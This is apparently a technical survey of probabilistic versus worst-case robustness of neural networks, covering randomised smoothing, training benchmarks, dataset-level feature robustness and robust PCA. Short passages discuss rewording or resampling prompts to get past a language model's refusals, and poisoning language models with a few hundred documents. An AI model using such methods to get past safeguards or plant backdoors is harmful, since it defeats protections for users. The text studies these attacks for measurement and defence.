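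*Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) uses "probabilistic robustness" differently, for a probability over the input distribution. In Zhao's version, both points are drawn at random from D. Given that they are close together, their outputs must, with high probability, differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. This version does not cover altered images that D would never produce. For networks with real-valued outputs, *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) estimates an upper bound on the mean squared error under random noise of a given size. The bound holds with high probability, and computing it requires only the network's outputs.

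### A vulnerable point in 100 dimensions

The definitions gave similar answers in one dimension, but they can disagree almost completely in many dimensions. Suppose that x lies at ℓ2 distance ε/2 from a flat decision boundary. A perturbation slightly longer than ε/2 can move x across the boundary, so x is vulnerable in any dimension. A uniformly random point in the ε-ball around x is across the boundary only if its displacement toward the boundary exceeds ε/2. Let t be this displacement divided by ε. Its density is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−1)/2) for t between −1 and 1, and β(x) is the probability that t exceeds 1/2.

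| Dimension d | Share of the ε-ball beyond the boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 19.6% |
| 10 | 4.1% |
| 100 | 0.0000038% |

In 100 dimensions, about one random perturbation in 26 million changes the label. A random perturbation spreads its length over all directions, so its displacement towards the boundary has a standard deviation of about 0.1ε, and crossing the boundary takes five standard deviations. If every input lay at this distance from the boundary, the share of vulnerable inputs would be 100% and the average failure probability would be 0.0000038%.

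The gap widens as the dimension d grows. For 1% of the ball to lie beyond a flat boundary, its radius must be about 4.4 times the distance to the boundary in 100 dimensions and 43 times in 10,000. This ratio grows roughly in proportion to √d. Fawzi and colleagues had already defined a measure of robustness to random noise alongside their mean minimal perturbation, to compare the two for the same classifier.

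### Estimating a rare failure

Plain sampling would need 26 million draws on average to find one successful perturbation in the 100-dimensional example. Webb and colleagues reduce this number with multi-level splitting, which estimates the probability of rare events. They score each perturbed input by how far the best competing class is ahead of the original one, so a score of zero or more means success. The method draws a set of perturbations, keeps those with the highest scores (for example, the top tenth), and copies them until the set is full again. It then moves each copy by small random steps that never take its score below the lowest score kept. The method repeats the selection, copying and moving until the lowest score kept reaches zero.

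The estimate of β(x) is the product of the shares kept in each round. In the example, seven rounds that each keep a tenth, followed by a round in which 38% succeed, give 0.1⁷ × 0.38 = 3.8 × 10⁻⁸. If no perturbation can succeed, the procedure would run forever, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the estimate falls below a preset minimum and report zero. This zero is a statistical conclusion that β(x) is very small, not a certificate.

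### Between the average and the worst case

A classifier's loss at x + v can also be averaged in a way that gives more weight to bad perturbations. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, raise the loss ℓ to a power q before averaging and then take the q-th root:

(E_{v ~ P}[ℓ(x + v)^q])^(1/q)

At q = 1, this expression is the average loss under random perturbations. As q grows, it approaches the largest loss in the ball if the loss is continuous. For a loss that is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, the expression equals β(x)^(1/q). At the vulnerable point in 100 dimensions, it rises from 0.000000038 at q = 1 to 0.18 at q = 10, 0.84 at q = 100 and 0.98 at q = 1,000.

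Rice and colleagues measured the cross-entropy loss of CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.03.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The ordinary network is better on average, but the ranking has reversed by q = 10. For large q, a few perturbations with very high loss dominate the result, and random draws tend to miss them. At q = 1,000, plain sampling with 500 draws gave the ordinary network a value of only 1.216. Rice and colleagues obtained 4.991 with a sampler that starts from random perturbations and gradually shifts towards high-loss ones. Robey and colleagues object that q has no direct interpretation, whereas κ is the share of perturbations a user is willing to let fail.

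### The case for random perturbations

Much of the argument for random perturbations concerns safety when there is no attacker. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody can expect it to withstand every perturbation, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to sell. The distance to the nearest adversarial example helps little with that decision because it does not measure how common such examples are. Zhao likewise associates worst-case robustness with security, and probabilistic robustness with safety and reliability, where keeping the risk below an agreed threshold is enough.

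Robustness to most perturbations also lowers accuracy less than robustness to all of them. For the two Gaussian clouds described earlier, Robey and colleagues prove that the best linear classifier's error with tolerance κ exceeds the lowest possible ordinary error by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the dimension and 0 < κ ≤ 1/2. When κ = 0, so that the classifier must be right for every perturbation, the gap does not shrink. In the earlier example, an attack lowered accuracy from 97.7% to 93.3%. If the classifier only has to be right for 99% of perturbations, accuracy is 97.0% in 100 dimensions and 97.6% in 3,072.

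The proof relies on the same geometry as the ball example. With κ = 1%, the adversary's effective reach is the distance at which a flat boundary cuts off 1% of the ball. This distance is about 0.23ε in 100 dimensions and 0.04ε in 3,072. The loss of accuracy therefore vanishes as the dimension grows because the requirement becomes weaker, until it excludes little more than points almost on the boundary.

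Robey and colleagues also compare how many training examples worst-case and probabilistic robust learning require. For any tolerance κ₀ below one half, they construct a class of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs a number of examples proportional to log(1/κ₀), while a constant number is enough for any tolerance between κ₀ and 1 − κ₀. This proves that allowing a tolerance can greatly reduce the number of examples needed for some classes, but the class depends on κ₀, and the result does not cover neural networks in general.

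### The reply

An adversary chooses perturbations rather than drawing them at random. Someone trying random perturbations in the 100-dimensional example would need about 18 million attempts for an even chance of success, but anyone who can compute the classifier's gradient knows at once which way to move. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* mentions unsophisticated attackers who rely on random noise, and for them β(x) is the relevant number.

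Robey and colleagues found that a network can be robust to most random perturbations and still misclassify almost every image under attack. Their training method draws random perturbations of each image and minimises the average loss over the worst few. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the resulting network labelled 88.55% of test images correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations, compared with 82.90% for the best network trained on adversarial examples. Under attack, the first network's accuracy was 0.71% and the second's was 50.02%. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3, their method did slightly better than a standard form of adversarial training on the random test (98.54% against 98.34%) but much worse under attack (26.03% against 94.45%).

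The other objection is that the result depends on the choice of P. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested a network that classified 90.68% of unaltered tissue images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% under random changes of colour saturation and 40.20% under motion blur. A larger network with higher accuracy on unaltered images did little better under motion blur, at 40.74%. A probabilistic robustness figure for either network would mean little without the type of corruption.

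### Which training method gives the most

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on 229 networks and seven datasets. It concluded that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and usually by more than methods designed for that purpose. The table gives some of its results for CIFAR-10 and one network design. An image passes the random test if the network labels it correctly under at least 99% of uniform perturbations of up to 0.03 in ℓ∞. C&W is a strong attack. The column for all images multiplies accuracy by the pass rate among correctly classified images, so every misclassified image counts as a failure.

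| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under C&W | Pass rate, correctly classified images | Pass rate, all images | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 3 |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.02% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 3 |
| Method of Robey and colleagues | 89.91% | 0% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 61 |
| On adversarial examples | 83.83% | 49.18% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 30 |
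| AT-PR | 86.35% | 47.39% | 98.24% | 84.8% | 160 |

AT-PR is a form of adversarial training that looks for the adversarial example surrounded by the widest region of other adversarial examples, instead of the one with the highest loss.

The ranking depends on which images are scored. Zhang and colleagues scored only correctly classified images and criticised the code of Robey and colleagues for including the rest, arguing that a wrong prediction is not robust even if perturbations leave it unchanged. But Robey and colleagues compare predictions with the true label, so such a prediction already fails their test. Scoring only correctly classified images does not penalise adversarial training for its loss of accuracy. When all images are scored, training on uniform noise ranks first of the five methods and adversarial training ranks last.

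Adversarial training does better at larger perturbations by either measure. For random noise of up to 0.12, four times the budget in the table, the average probability that a correctly classified image keeps its label was 94.85% after adversarial training, 70.48% after training on uniform noise and 47.07% after ordinary training. Multiplying by accuracy gives about 80%, 66% and 45%. But adversarial training generalised less well. Its average probabilistic robustness at a budget of 0.03 was 11.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 4.8 points for training on uniform noise. Robey and colleagues had described their method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in this comparison each epoch of their method took twice as long.

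Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate methods for probabilistic robustness may have little practical use. The figures support this for users who also expect attacks or unusually strong noise. But for users who expect only mild noise, training on noise gives more correct answers and takes a tenth of the computation.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) bring the two approaches closer together in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. They derive a lower bound on probabilistic robustness from the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the true label. A network that picks the wrong label gives the true one a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. By Markov's inequality, β(x) is at most the average loss under P divided by 0.69. For example, if the average loss is 0.07, at most about 10% of perturbations succeed. Zhang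 et al. express the average loss in terms of the divergence between P and a second distribution that favours points with high loss, and training pushes the two distributions apart. In practice, the method trains on adversarial examples but gives less weight to the most extreme ones. In their experiments, this consistently improved probabilistic robustness, and adding the same weights to standard adversarial training also improved it.

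### When the distribution is unknown

Engineers rarely know the distribution of the noise a system will encounter. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* replaces the single distribution P with a set of admissible distributions and takes the lowest probabilistic robustness over the set. The result lies between worst-case robustness and the probabilistic robustness for any distribution in the set. If the set contains every distribution on the ε-ball, including those that put all their probability on one perturbation, the result equals worst-case robustness.

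The failure rate also depends on whether the perturbation distribution may vary with the input. For the threshold classifier, uniform noise changes 5% of the labels on average. If the same distribution must be used for all inputs, the worst choice is the fixed shift from the earlier example, which changes 10%. If the distribution may vary with the input, the worst choice changes the labels of all vulnerable inputs, which are 20% of the total.

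The method searches for a bad distribution by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions, with a small neural network that can adjust the mixture to each image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, this gave lower robustness estimates than the usual fixed distributions. The true minimum can be lower still, because the search covers only a limited family of distributions and may miss the worst one in that family. The user still has to decide which distributions are admissible.

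### Probabilities inside probabilities

Robey and colleagues measure the probability, over inputs, that a statement about a probability over perturbations is true. Nobody can compute β(x) exactly, so a tester runs a statistical test for each input, which adds another probability, α, that the test gives the wrong verdict. Mu and Lim, in *Get Global Guarantees*, complain that these nested probabilities are hard to interpret and that both κ and α need justification. A developer can also raise a network's score by choosing looser values of κ and α.

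They propose a single probability instead, which they call tower robustness. It is the probability T that the classifier labels a random perturbation of a random input correctly:

T = Pr_{x, v}[h(x + v) = y]

The name comes from the tower law, by which the average over inputs of each input's average equals the overall average. If S is the share of inputs at which at most a share κ of perturbations lead to a wrong label, then

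(1 − κ)S ≤ T ≤ 1 − κ(1 − S)

The lower bound holds because each input within the tolerance contributes at least 1 − κ, and the upper bound holds because every other input contributes at most 1 − κ. With κ = 10% and S = 90%, T lies between 81% and 99%. Allowing for errors in the tests, Mu and Lim obtain a lower bound of (1 − κ)(S' − α)/(1 + α), where S' is the share of inputs that pass. With this bound, stricter values of κ and α can raise the guarantee instead of lowering the score. At κ = α = 10%, the bound is at most 73.6%, even if every input passes.

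They use an exact binomial test to decide whether an input passes. For κ = 1% and α = 5%, the test requires 299 random perturbations with no errors. They report that Robey and colleagues drew only 100 perturbations per input. With 100 draws, an input at which 3% of perturbations cause errors has a 19% chance of showing at most one error, and therefore of passing at κ = 1%.

One of their arguments for the exact test does not work. For two errors in 30 perturbations, an approximate method gives a confidence interval that starts at 1.53%, which they say leads to the false conclusion that the error rate is at most 1%. But the whole interval is above 1%, which supports the opposite conclusion. So does the exact test, since an error rate of 1% would produce two or more errors only 3.6% of the time.

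On CIFAR-10, the network trained with Robey and colleagues' method had the highest guarantee, above 90.6%, and the one trained with standard adversarial training came second at just over 80%. Tower robustness counts all images, which helps explain why this ranking differs from *PRBench*'s.

Tower robustness removes κ and α from the definition but keeps P and ε. It also discards information about how failures are distributed across inputs. A value of 99% can mean that every input fails under 1% of perturbations, or that 1% of inputs fail under all of them. In the second case, someone could identify the failing inputs and handle them separately. The nested measure and the share of vulnerable inputs both distinguish the two cases. If wrong labels count as failures and the classifier is right on all the unaltered inputs in the first case, the share of vulnerable inputs is 100% in that case and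 1% in the second.

### From Gaussian noise to a worst-case radius

A probability under random noise can nevertheless give a worst-case guarantee if the noise becomes part of the classifier. Randomised smoothing, which Mu and Lim attribute to Cohen and colleagues, replaces a classifier h with a smoothed classifier g. To label x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and returns the label that h is most likely to give. If this label has probability p above one half, no perturbation of ℓ2 length less than

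σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the output of g. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal number falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The proof looks for the worst possible h. Let R be the region where h gives the top label, so that x plus noise lands in R with probability p. When the adversary moves x by v, the centre of the noise moves too, and the probability of landing in R can fall. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, it falls most if R is a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to v. The distance from x to this boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p), since the noise stays inside with probability p. After a move of length ‖v‖ towards the boundary, the probability of landing in R is

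Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖v‖/σ)

This stays above one half as long as ‖v‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), so the top label remains the most likely. For a linear classifier, R is a half-space, and the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary.

The guarantee is consistent with the ball example because the noise is much larger than the perturbations the guarantee covers. In 3,072 dimensions, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, compared with a certified radius of 1.16. Requiring the same label under 99% of such noise is far stricter than requiring it under 99% of perturbations of length up to 1.16.

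Smoothing also connects the nested probability to Definition 1. If the top label has a probability above 1 − κ at x, x is not a vulnerable point of g for a budget of σΦ⁻¹(1 − κ). So the share of inputs where g is vulnerable at this budget is at most the share where the top label has a probability of 1 − κ or less. The bound applies only to g, and the original classifier h may still be fragile at every input. Zhao therefore classifies smoothing as a way to certify a radius, even though it uses random perturbations.

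Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the radius depends on how many noisy copies the network labels. If all 1,000 copies receive the same label, p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.37 at σ = 0.5. If all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the radius is 1.72. A radius of 3 would require about three billion copies, all with the same label. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

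### Models with random outputs

Definition 1 assumes that f(x) is a fixed number. Language models and image generators usually draw their outputs at random, so two runs on the same prompt can differ even without a perturbation. If a language model refuses a harmful request in 99% of runs, two independent runs disagree about 2% of the time, and a test that compared single outputs would count each disagreement as a failure of robustness.

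The definition applies again if f(x) is the probability of a specified outcome, such as a refusal, because this probability is an ordinary function of the prompt. The distance can be the number of changed characters, and δ is then a change in probability. If some rewording within the budget lowers the refusal rate from 99% to 90%, the prompt is vulnerable at δ = 0.05. An estimate of a 90% rate from 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so a tester needs many runs for each rewording.

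Zhao describes a version for text-to-image models, in which robustness is the probability that randomly altering characters in the prompt does not change the output. The tester generates one set of images from the original prompt and another from an altered prompt, then compares the two sets to decide whether the output changed. A sequential test lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, which matters because every alteration requires a whole set of images.

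The probability for a single run can understate the risk from an attacker who can try again. If the model refuses 99% of the time, the chance of at least one answer in 100 runs is 63%, even if the attacker never changes the prompt. If it refuses 90% of the time, the chance of at least one answer in 10 runs is 65%.

Randomness can also serve as a defence. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes SmoothLLM, which runs a language model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority. If the model refuses each altered copy with probability 90%, the majority of 11 copies will be refusals 99.97% of the time. An adversary who knows about the defence can look for a prompt that still works after most random alterations, so the 90% must hold even for the worst prompt within the adversary's budget.

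## Robustness of features computed from a whole dataset

Definition 1 applies to functions that assign a value to one input at a time, but some quantities also depend on the other inputs. An exam candidate's percentile, for example, depends on everyone else's marks. Garg and colleagues therefore give Definition 2. They mainly use this one, because their features come from the geometry of a whole dataset.

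Let X = (x₁, …, xₙ) be a dataset of n points in ℝᵈ, and let F be a function that maps X to a vector of n feature values. The i-th entry, F(X)ᵢ, is the value of the point xᵢ. F is (ε, δ) robust to adversarial perturbations for X if

‖F(X) − F(X')‖ ≤ δ for every dataset X' with dist(X, X') ≤ ε

The distance between two datasets is the largest distance that any point moves, dist(X, X') = maxᵢ dist(xᵢ, x'ᵢ), and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. The definition describes F on one given dataset and involves no probability. The same F can be robust for one dataset and fragile for another, so Garg and colleagues look for an F that is as robust as possible on average over datasets drawn from D.

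### Two different measures of distance

Taking the maximum over points limits each point's change to ε, as in Definition 1. The adversary can move every point by ε at once, but cannot move one point farther by moving others less. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2019) allows this trade, because it limits only the square root of the sum of all squared changes in the dataset. With 10,000 points, moving each by an ℓ2 distance of ε gives a total of 100ε. An adversary with that limit could instead move a single point by 100ε, which may no longer be a small change. A limit of ε on the average distance is looser still, since it lets a single point move by 10,000ε.

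Measuring the change in the outputs by the largest change in any one value would be too strict for most purposes. A large change in one value would make F fragile, however stable the others were, much like requiring γ = 0 in Definition 1. The Euclidean norm permits exceptions but limits their number and size together. If n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, one value can change by 0.05 if no others change, 100 values can change by 0.005 each, or all 10,000 can change by 0.0005 each.

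### How far most values can move

Garg and colleagues note that if F is (ε, δ) robust for X, then 99% of the feature values change by at most 10δ/√n when the adversary perturbs each point by at most ε. This is because the squares of the changes add up to at most δ². If m values, with m at least 1, each change by more than kδ/√n, their squared changes add up to more than mk²δ²/n, so m must be less than n/k². For k = 10, this means that fewer than 1% of the values can change by more than 10δ/√n.

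With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit for the 99% is 0.005. Whether that is small depends on the scale of F. Garg and colleagues scale F so that its values have a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.01 here, so 99% of the values move by at most half a standard deviation.

The choice of k = 10 is arbitrary, and k = 1/δ makes δ easier to interpret. The limit kδ/√n is then 1/√n, and the share of values that can change by more than this typical size is less than δ².

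| δ | Limit for 99% of values, relative to the typical size | Share that can change by more than the typical size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | less than 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 1 | less than 1% |
| 0.5 | 5 | less than 25% |
| 1 | 10 | less than 100% |

A δ of 0.5 allows almost a quarter of the values to change by more than the typical difference between points, and at δ = 1 the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

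### Excluding trivial functions

Without further conditions, Definition 2 is easy to satisfy. A constant function is (ε, 0) robust for every dataset and every ε. Dividing a function by 1,000 also divides its δ by 1,000, so a fragile function with δ = 50 becomes one with δ = 0.05, although the two contain the same information. Garg and colleagues rule out both with a condition on the variation across the dataset:

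Σᵢ (F(X)ᵢ − F̄)² = 1

Here F̄ is the average of the n values. The condition requires the squared deviations from F̄ to sum to 1, so the variance is 1/n and the standard deviation is 1/√n. A constant function cannot meet the condition, because its sum is 0 at any scale. For the function divided by 1,000, the sum is a million times too small, and multiplying the values by 1,000 to correct this restores the original δ.

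A second trivial answer satisfies this condition. F can assign 1/√n to the first half of the list and −1/√n to the second half, whatever the points are. The total variance is then 1, and no perturbation changes the values. Garg and colleagues exclude this function by requiring that reordering the points only reorders the values in the same way. The function above violates this requirement because swapping the first and last points leaves the value in each position unchanged. The requirement also forces F to give identical points identical values, because swapping them doesn't change the dataset. Lower bounds on δ rely on it too, since an adversary can swap two points that lie within ε of each other.

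Some features that meet the two conditions are still of little use. Suppose one point in the dataset lies far from all the others. A feature can give this point a value of almost 1 and each of the other 9,999 points a value of about −0.0001. Its total variance is 1, and it does not depend on the order of the points. It is also perfectly robust if the isolated point's distance to its nearest neighbour exceeds every other point's nearest-neighbour distance by more than 4ε, because a perturbation can change each such distance by at most 2ε. The feature identifies the outlier but does not distinguish among the other points. Here 0.01 is much larger than the typical size of the values, and the 99% statement does not show how little they vary.

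### When each value depends only on its own point

Suppose F(X)ᵢ = f(xᵢ) for a fixed function f, so that each value depends on only one point. Each definition then implies a version of the other. Since δ now limits the change in the whole vector, let t be the output tolerance at a single point.

If F is (ε, δ) robust for X, then f is (ε, t, δ²/(nt²)) robust for every t above 0, under the uniform distribution over the points of X. To prove this, let m be the number of vulnerable points. Each has a perturbation that changes its value by at least t. Applying these perturbations together and leaving the other points unchanged gives a dataset X' within ε of X, because no point moves by more than ε. The squared changes add up to at least mt² and at most δ², so m is at most δ²/t², and the share of vulnerable points is at most δ²/(nt²). With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and t = 0.005, at most 1% of the points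 are vulnerable.

For the converse, suppose that f is (ε, t, γ) robust under the same distribution and that all its values lie in an interval of length B. At most γn points are vulnerable, and each adds at most B² to the sum of squared changes. Each of the other points adds less than t². F is therefore (ε, δ) robust for X with

δ = √(n(t² + γB²))

Applying one link after the other loses a lot. Starting from δ = 0.05, the first link gives γ = 1% at t = 0.005. If the values of f span B = 0.05, the second link turns these numbers into δ ≈ 0.71, about 14 times the original. The loss arises because γ describes the changes at only one tolerance. Let γ(t) be the exact share of points that are vulnerable at tolerance t. The smallest valid δ then satisfies

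δ² = n ∫₀^∞ 2t γ(t) dt

This holds because both sides equal the largest change the adversary can cause at each point, squared and summed over all points. Definition 2 therefore reduces the curve of γ against the tolerance to one number, and the factor t gives large changes more weight.

For example, let f(x) = x² as before, with 10,000 points spaced evenly between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1. The largest change at each point is 0.2x + 0.01, and the root mean square of these changes is about 0.124. The values of f have a standard deviation of about 0.298, so scaling f to a total variance of 1 gives δ ≈ 0.124/0.298 ≈ 0.42. The first link then implies that at most 43% of points can change by 0.19 or more on the original scale. The true share, found earlier, is 10%.

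Both links concern only the n points in X. If someone chose f before drawing X, the share of vulnerable points in X estimates the share under D, with the sampling error described earlier. If they used X to choose f, the values may be more stable on those points than on new ones.

### When values depend on the whole dataset

The first link fails for features whose values each depend on many points. Definition 2 limits how many values can change a lot under any one perturbation of the dataset, but different perturbations can change different values.

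An example shows how large the gap can be. Take 10,000 points with two coordinates each. The first coordinate is 1 for half the points and −1 for the other half, and the second is 0 for all of them. F assigns 0.01 to each point whose first coordinate is positive and −0.01 to each point whose first coordinate is negative. If a single point has the highest second coordinate, F then adds 0.05 to that point's value. In the original dataset all the points tie, so F adds nothing, and the total variance is exactly 1. Renumbering the points renumbers their values in the same way.

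With a budget of ε = 0.1, the adversary cannot change the sign of any first coordinate. It can break the tie, but only one point can then have the highest second coordinate, so at most one value changes, and it changes by 0.05. F is therefore (0.1, 0.05) robust for this dataset. Yet the adversary can choose any point and raise its second coordinate, so every point is vulnerable at t = 0.05, which is five times the typical size of the values. The first link would have limited the share of vulnerable points to 0.01%.

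The order of choices explains the difference. For every perturbed dataset X', Definition 2 implies that a randomly drawn i satisfies

Pr[|F(X)ᵢ − F(X')ᵢ| ≥ t] ≤ δ²/(nt²)

In Definition 2 the adversary chooses X' before the random draw, whereas in Definition 1 it chooses afterwards. For features that depend on the whole dataset, the 99% statement holds for each perturbation separately, but there may be no fixed 99% of the points that are safe from all perturbations. Definition 2 therefore protects someone who cares about the dataset as a whole, such as a researcher training a classifier on the features, but gives much less protection to a person whose own record an adversary has targeted.

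The same distinction matters for classifiers that label many things from one shared input. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, study networks that label every node of a graph, using the attributes of the nodes and the links between them. Earlier methods certified each node separately and counted the successes. This count assumes that the adversary can use a different altered graph against each node, although all the labels come from a single graph. If Sᵢ(X') is 1 when the label of node i survives the change to X' and 0 otherwise, the two counts satisfy

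Σᵢ min Sᵢ(X') ≤ min Σᵢ Sᵢ(X')

where each minimum is over all permitted X'. The separate count is on the left, and the number of labels that survive every single attack is on the right. In the example with 10,000 points, if a change of 0.05 counts as a failure, the left side is 0 and the right side is 9,999.

Computing the right side exactly is usually intractable. Schuchardt and colleagues derive a lower bound from the fact that a node's label depends only on its neighbourhood in the graph. Suppose that 100 nodes have separate neighbourhoods, that changing any one label takes at least 5 alterations in its neighbourhood, and that the adversary can make 20 alterations in total. Certifying each node separately would certify none of them, because 20 alterations might be enough to change any one label. But the adversary can change at most four labels at once, so at least 96 must stay the same.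 For real graphs, where neighbourhoods overlap, a linear program computes how an adversary could best divide its alterations. On Citeseer, a standard dataset for this task, the method raised the average number of certifiable attribute changes from 7 to 351.

Part of this gain comes from the total budget, which Definition 2 does not have. If every node had its own budget and its label depended only on its own attributes, the adversary could carry out all the separate attacks at once and the two counts would be equal. The first link covers this case.

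### Small changes to every point or large changes to a few

An adversary who can alter the dataset may also be able to alter a model's training data, which is called data poisoning. This attack usually differs from the threat in Definition 2 because the attacker controls only a few points but can change them arbitrarily. Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, call such changes "global but sparse" and contrast them with "dense but local" changes, which affect every point slightly. Miscalibrated sensors can cause dense but local changes without any attacker.

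A method can be robust to small changes in every data point but not to the replacement of a few points, or vice versa. Moving each of 10,000 numbers by at most 0.01 shifts their mean by at most 0.01, but replacing a single number can shift the mean by any amount. Replacing 1% of the numbers changes the share that are at least 0.5 by at most one percentage point, but if all the numbers equal 0.495, adding 0.01 to each raises that share from 0 to 100%.

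The field of robust statistics has mostly studied the first kind. Its standard measure is the breakdown point, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Robust statistics* defines as the largest fraction of arbitrary outliers an estimator can tolerate without becoming unbounded. The breakdown point is zero for the mean and almost one half for the median. Definition 2 has no such fraction because its adversary may alter every point.

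In a survey of robust estimation, Hampel distinguished rounding and other "local inaccuracies" from "gross errors" such as misplaced decimal points. Davies and Gather, in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, object that the usual set of permitted corruptions, in which a small fraction of the data can be changed to anything, is "simply too small" because it leaves out realistic errors such as rounding, which can alter every observation. They prefer to compare distributions with a metric under which rounding is a small change. Under one such metric, the distance between the original and rounded data is only 1/n for n observations, provided the rounding is finer than the smallest gap between them.

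A few arbitrary documents can harm a language model more than a limit on their share of the dataset would suggest. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents compromised models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so their poisoned share was far lower. Definition 2 does not protect against this attack, because each poisoned document can differ from anything in the original dataset by much more than ε.

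One form of poisoning does match Definition 2. Image owners can add small perturbations to a whole collection so that a network trained on it learns little of use. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists several names for such images, including unlearnable examples, availability attacks and delusive attacks. The perturbations that work best against a trained network do not always spoil training. Adversarial examples from a standard attack with 20 steps do not, but examples from the same attack with 250 steps can. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports that the standard method perturbs every training image, and that when some images were left unperturbed, networks still learned from those and gained little from the rest.

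Pittas and Pensia study an adversary who first shifts all the points, subject to a limit on the average shift in every direction, and then replaces a small fraction of them. This limit still permits large total movements. For example, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 10,000 coordinates moves every point by about 1 in ℓ2, while the average shift along any one direction is only about 0.008. Pittas and Pensia prove that a family of existing methods for estimating a mean despite outliers also works against the combined attack, with an additional error at most proportional to the permitted average shift.

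This was not obvious, because those methods require the uncorrupted points to have limited variance, and a limit on the average shift still lets a few points move far enough to inflate that variance. Pittas and Pensia solve the problem by showing that the shifted dataset still contains a large, well-behaved subset. Definition 2 avoids the problem by limiting how far each point can move. If every point moves by at most ε in ℓ2, the standard deviation in any direction changes by at most ε.

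### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the most familiar way to compute features from a whole dataset. It finds the directions along which the data vary most and describes each point by its position along them. For a single fixed direction w, the feature is w·x divided by s√n, where s is the standard deviation of w·x across the dataset. This division gives the feature a total variance of 1. As with any linear function, the adversary can change w·x by up to ε‖w‖\*, and it can do so at all n points at once, so

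δ = ε‖w‖\*/s

Under ℓ2, all directions of length 1 have the same dual norm, so the most robust direction is the one with the largest s, which is the first principal component. For example, if ε = 0.1 and s = 2, then δ is 0.05. Under ℓ∞, the dual norm also depends on how the weights are spread across coordinates, so a direction with slightly less variance can be more robust if it uses fewer coordinates.

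Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, extend this trade-off to several directions at once. They project each point onto an r-dimensional subspace, chosen to stay close to the data without making the projection too sensitive to perturbations. Under ℓ∞, they measure sensitivity by K, the largest distance a point's projection can move when each coordinate of the point changes by at most 1. A perturbation within a budget of ε then moves each projection by at most εK, and all n of them together by at most εK√n in Euclidean norm, and an adversary can reach both limits.

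K equals the largest sum of absolute coordinates among the vectors of length 1 in the subspace. It lies between 1, for a single coordinate axis, and √d. Awasthi and colleagues tested how small K can be for CIFAR-10 images after expressing each image as a sum of waves. For each colour channel, which has 1,024 numbers, they found a 200-dimensional subspace that captured more than 99% of the signal and had a K between 19 and 21, compared with a maximum possible value of 32.

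Finding the best subspace for a given K is computationally intractable, but a polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximation whose projection error is arbitrarily close to twice the lowest possible error. K may exceed its target by a constant factor, which grows as the error approaches that limit.

So far, the adversary perturbs points after the subspace is chosen. Awasthi and colleagues also let it perturb every point in the dataset used to compute the subspace, which is the threat in Definition 2. Their reasons for studying this include data poisoning and low-precision arithmetic, which rounds every number in a dataset. The goal is to use only the perturbed data to find a subspace that fits the original data.

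This can work even if the perturbations are much larger than the data. Suppose each point has length 1 and 10,000 coordinates, and a subspace with K = 2.5 fits the original data well. If the adversary changes every coordinate by 0.1, each point moves by 10, ten times its length, but its projection onto that subspace moves by at most 0.25. The algorithm first searches for a dataset that is within the budget of the perturbed data and close to some low-dimensional subspace, then applies the approximate method to it. The result provably fits the original data too. Ignoring constant factors, the method works while ε is well below 1/K, or 0.4 in this example, whereas ordinary PCA is reliable only while ε is well below 1/√d, or 0.01.

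Features can fit the original data well without being robust in the sense of Definition 2. Suppose a dataset varies equally along two perpendicular directions and the positions along them are uncorrelated. A tiny perturbation can make PCA switch from one direction to the other. Both directions fit the data equally well, so the projection error hardly changes, but the new feature values are unrelated to the previous ones. With a total variance of 1, the feature values move by √2 in Euclidean norm.

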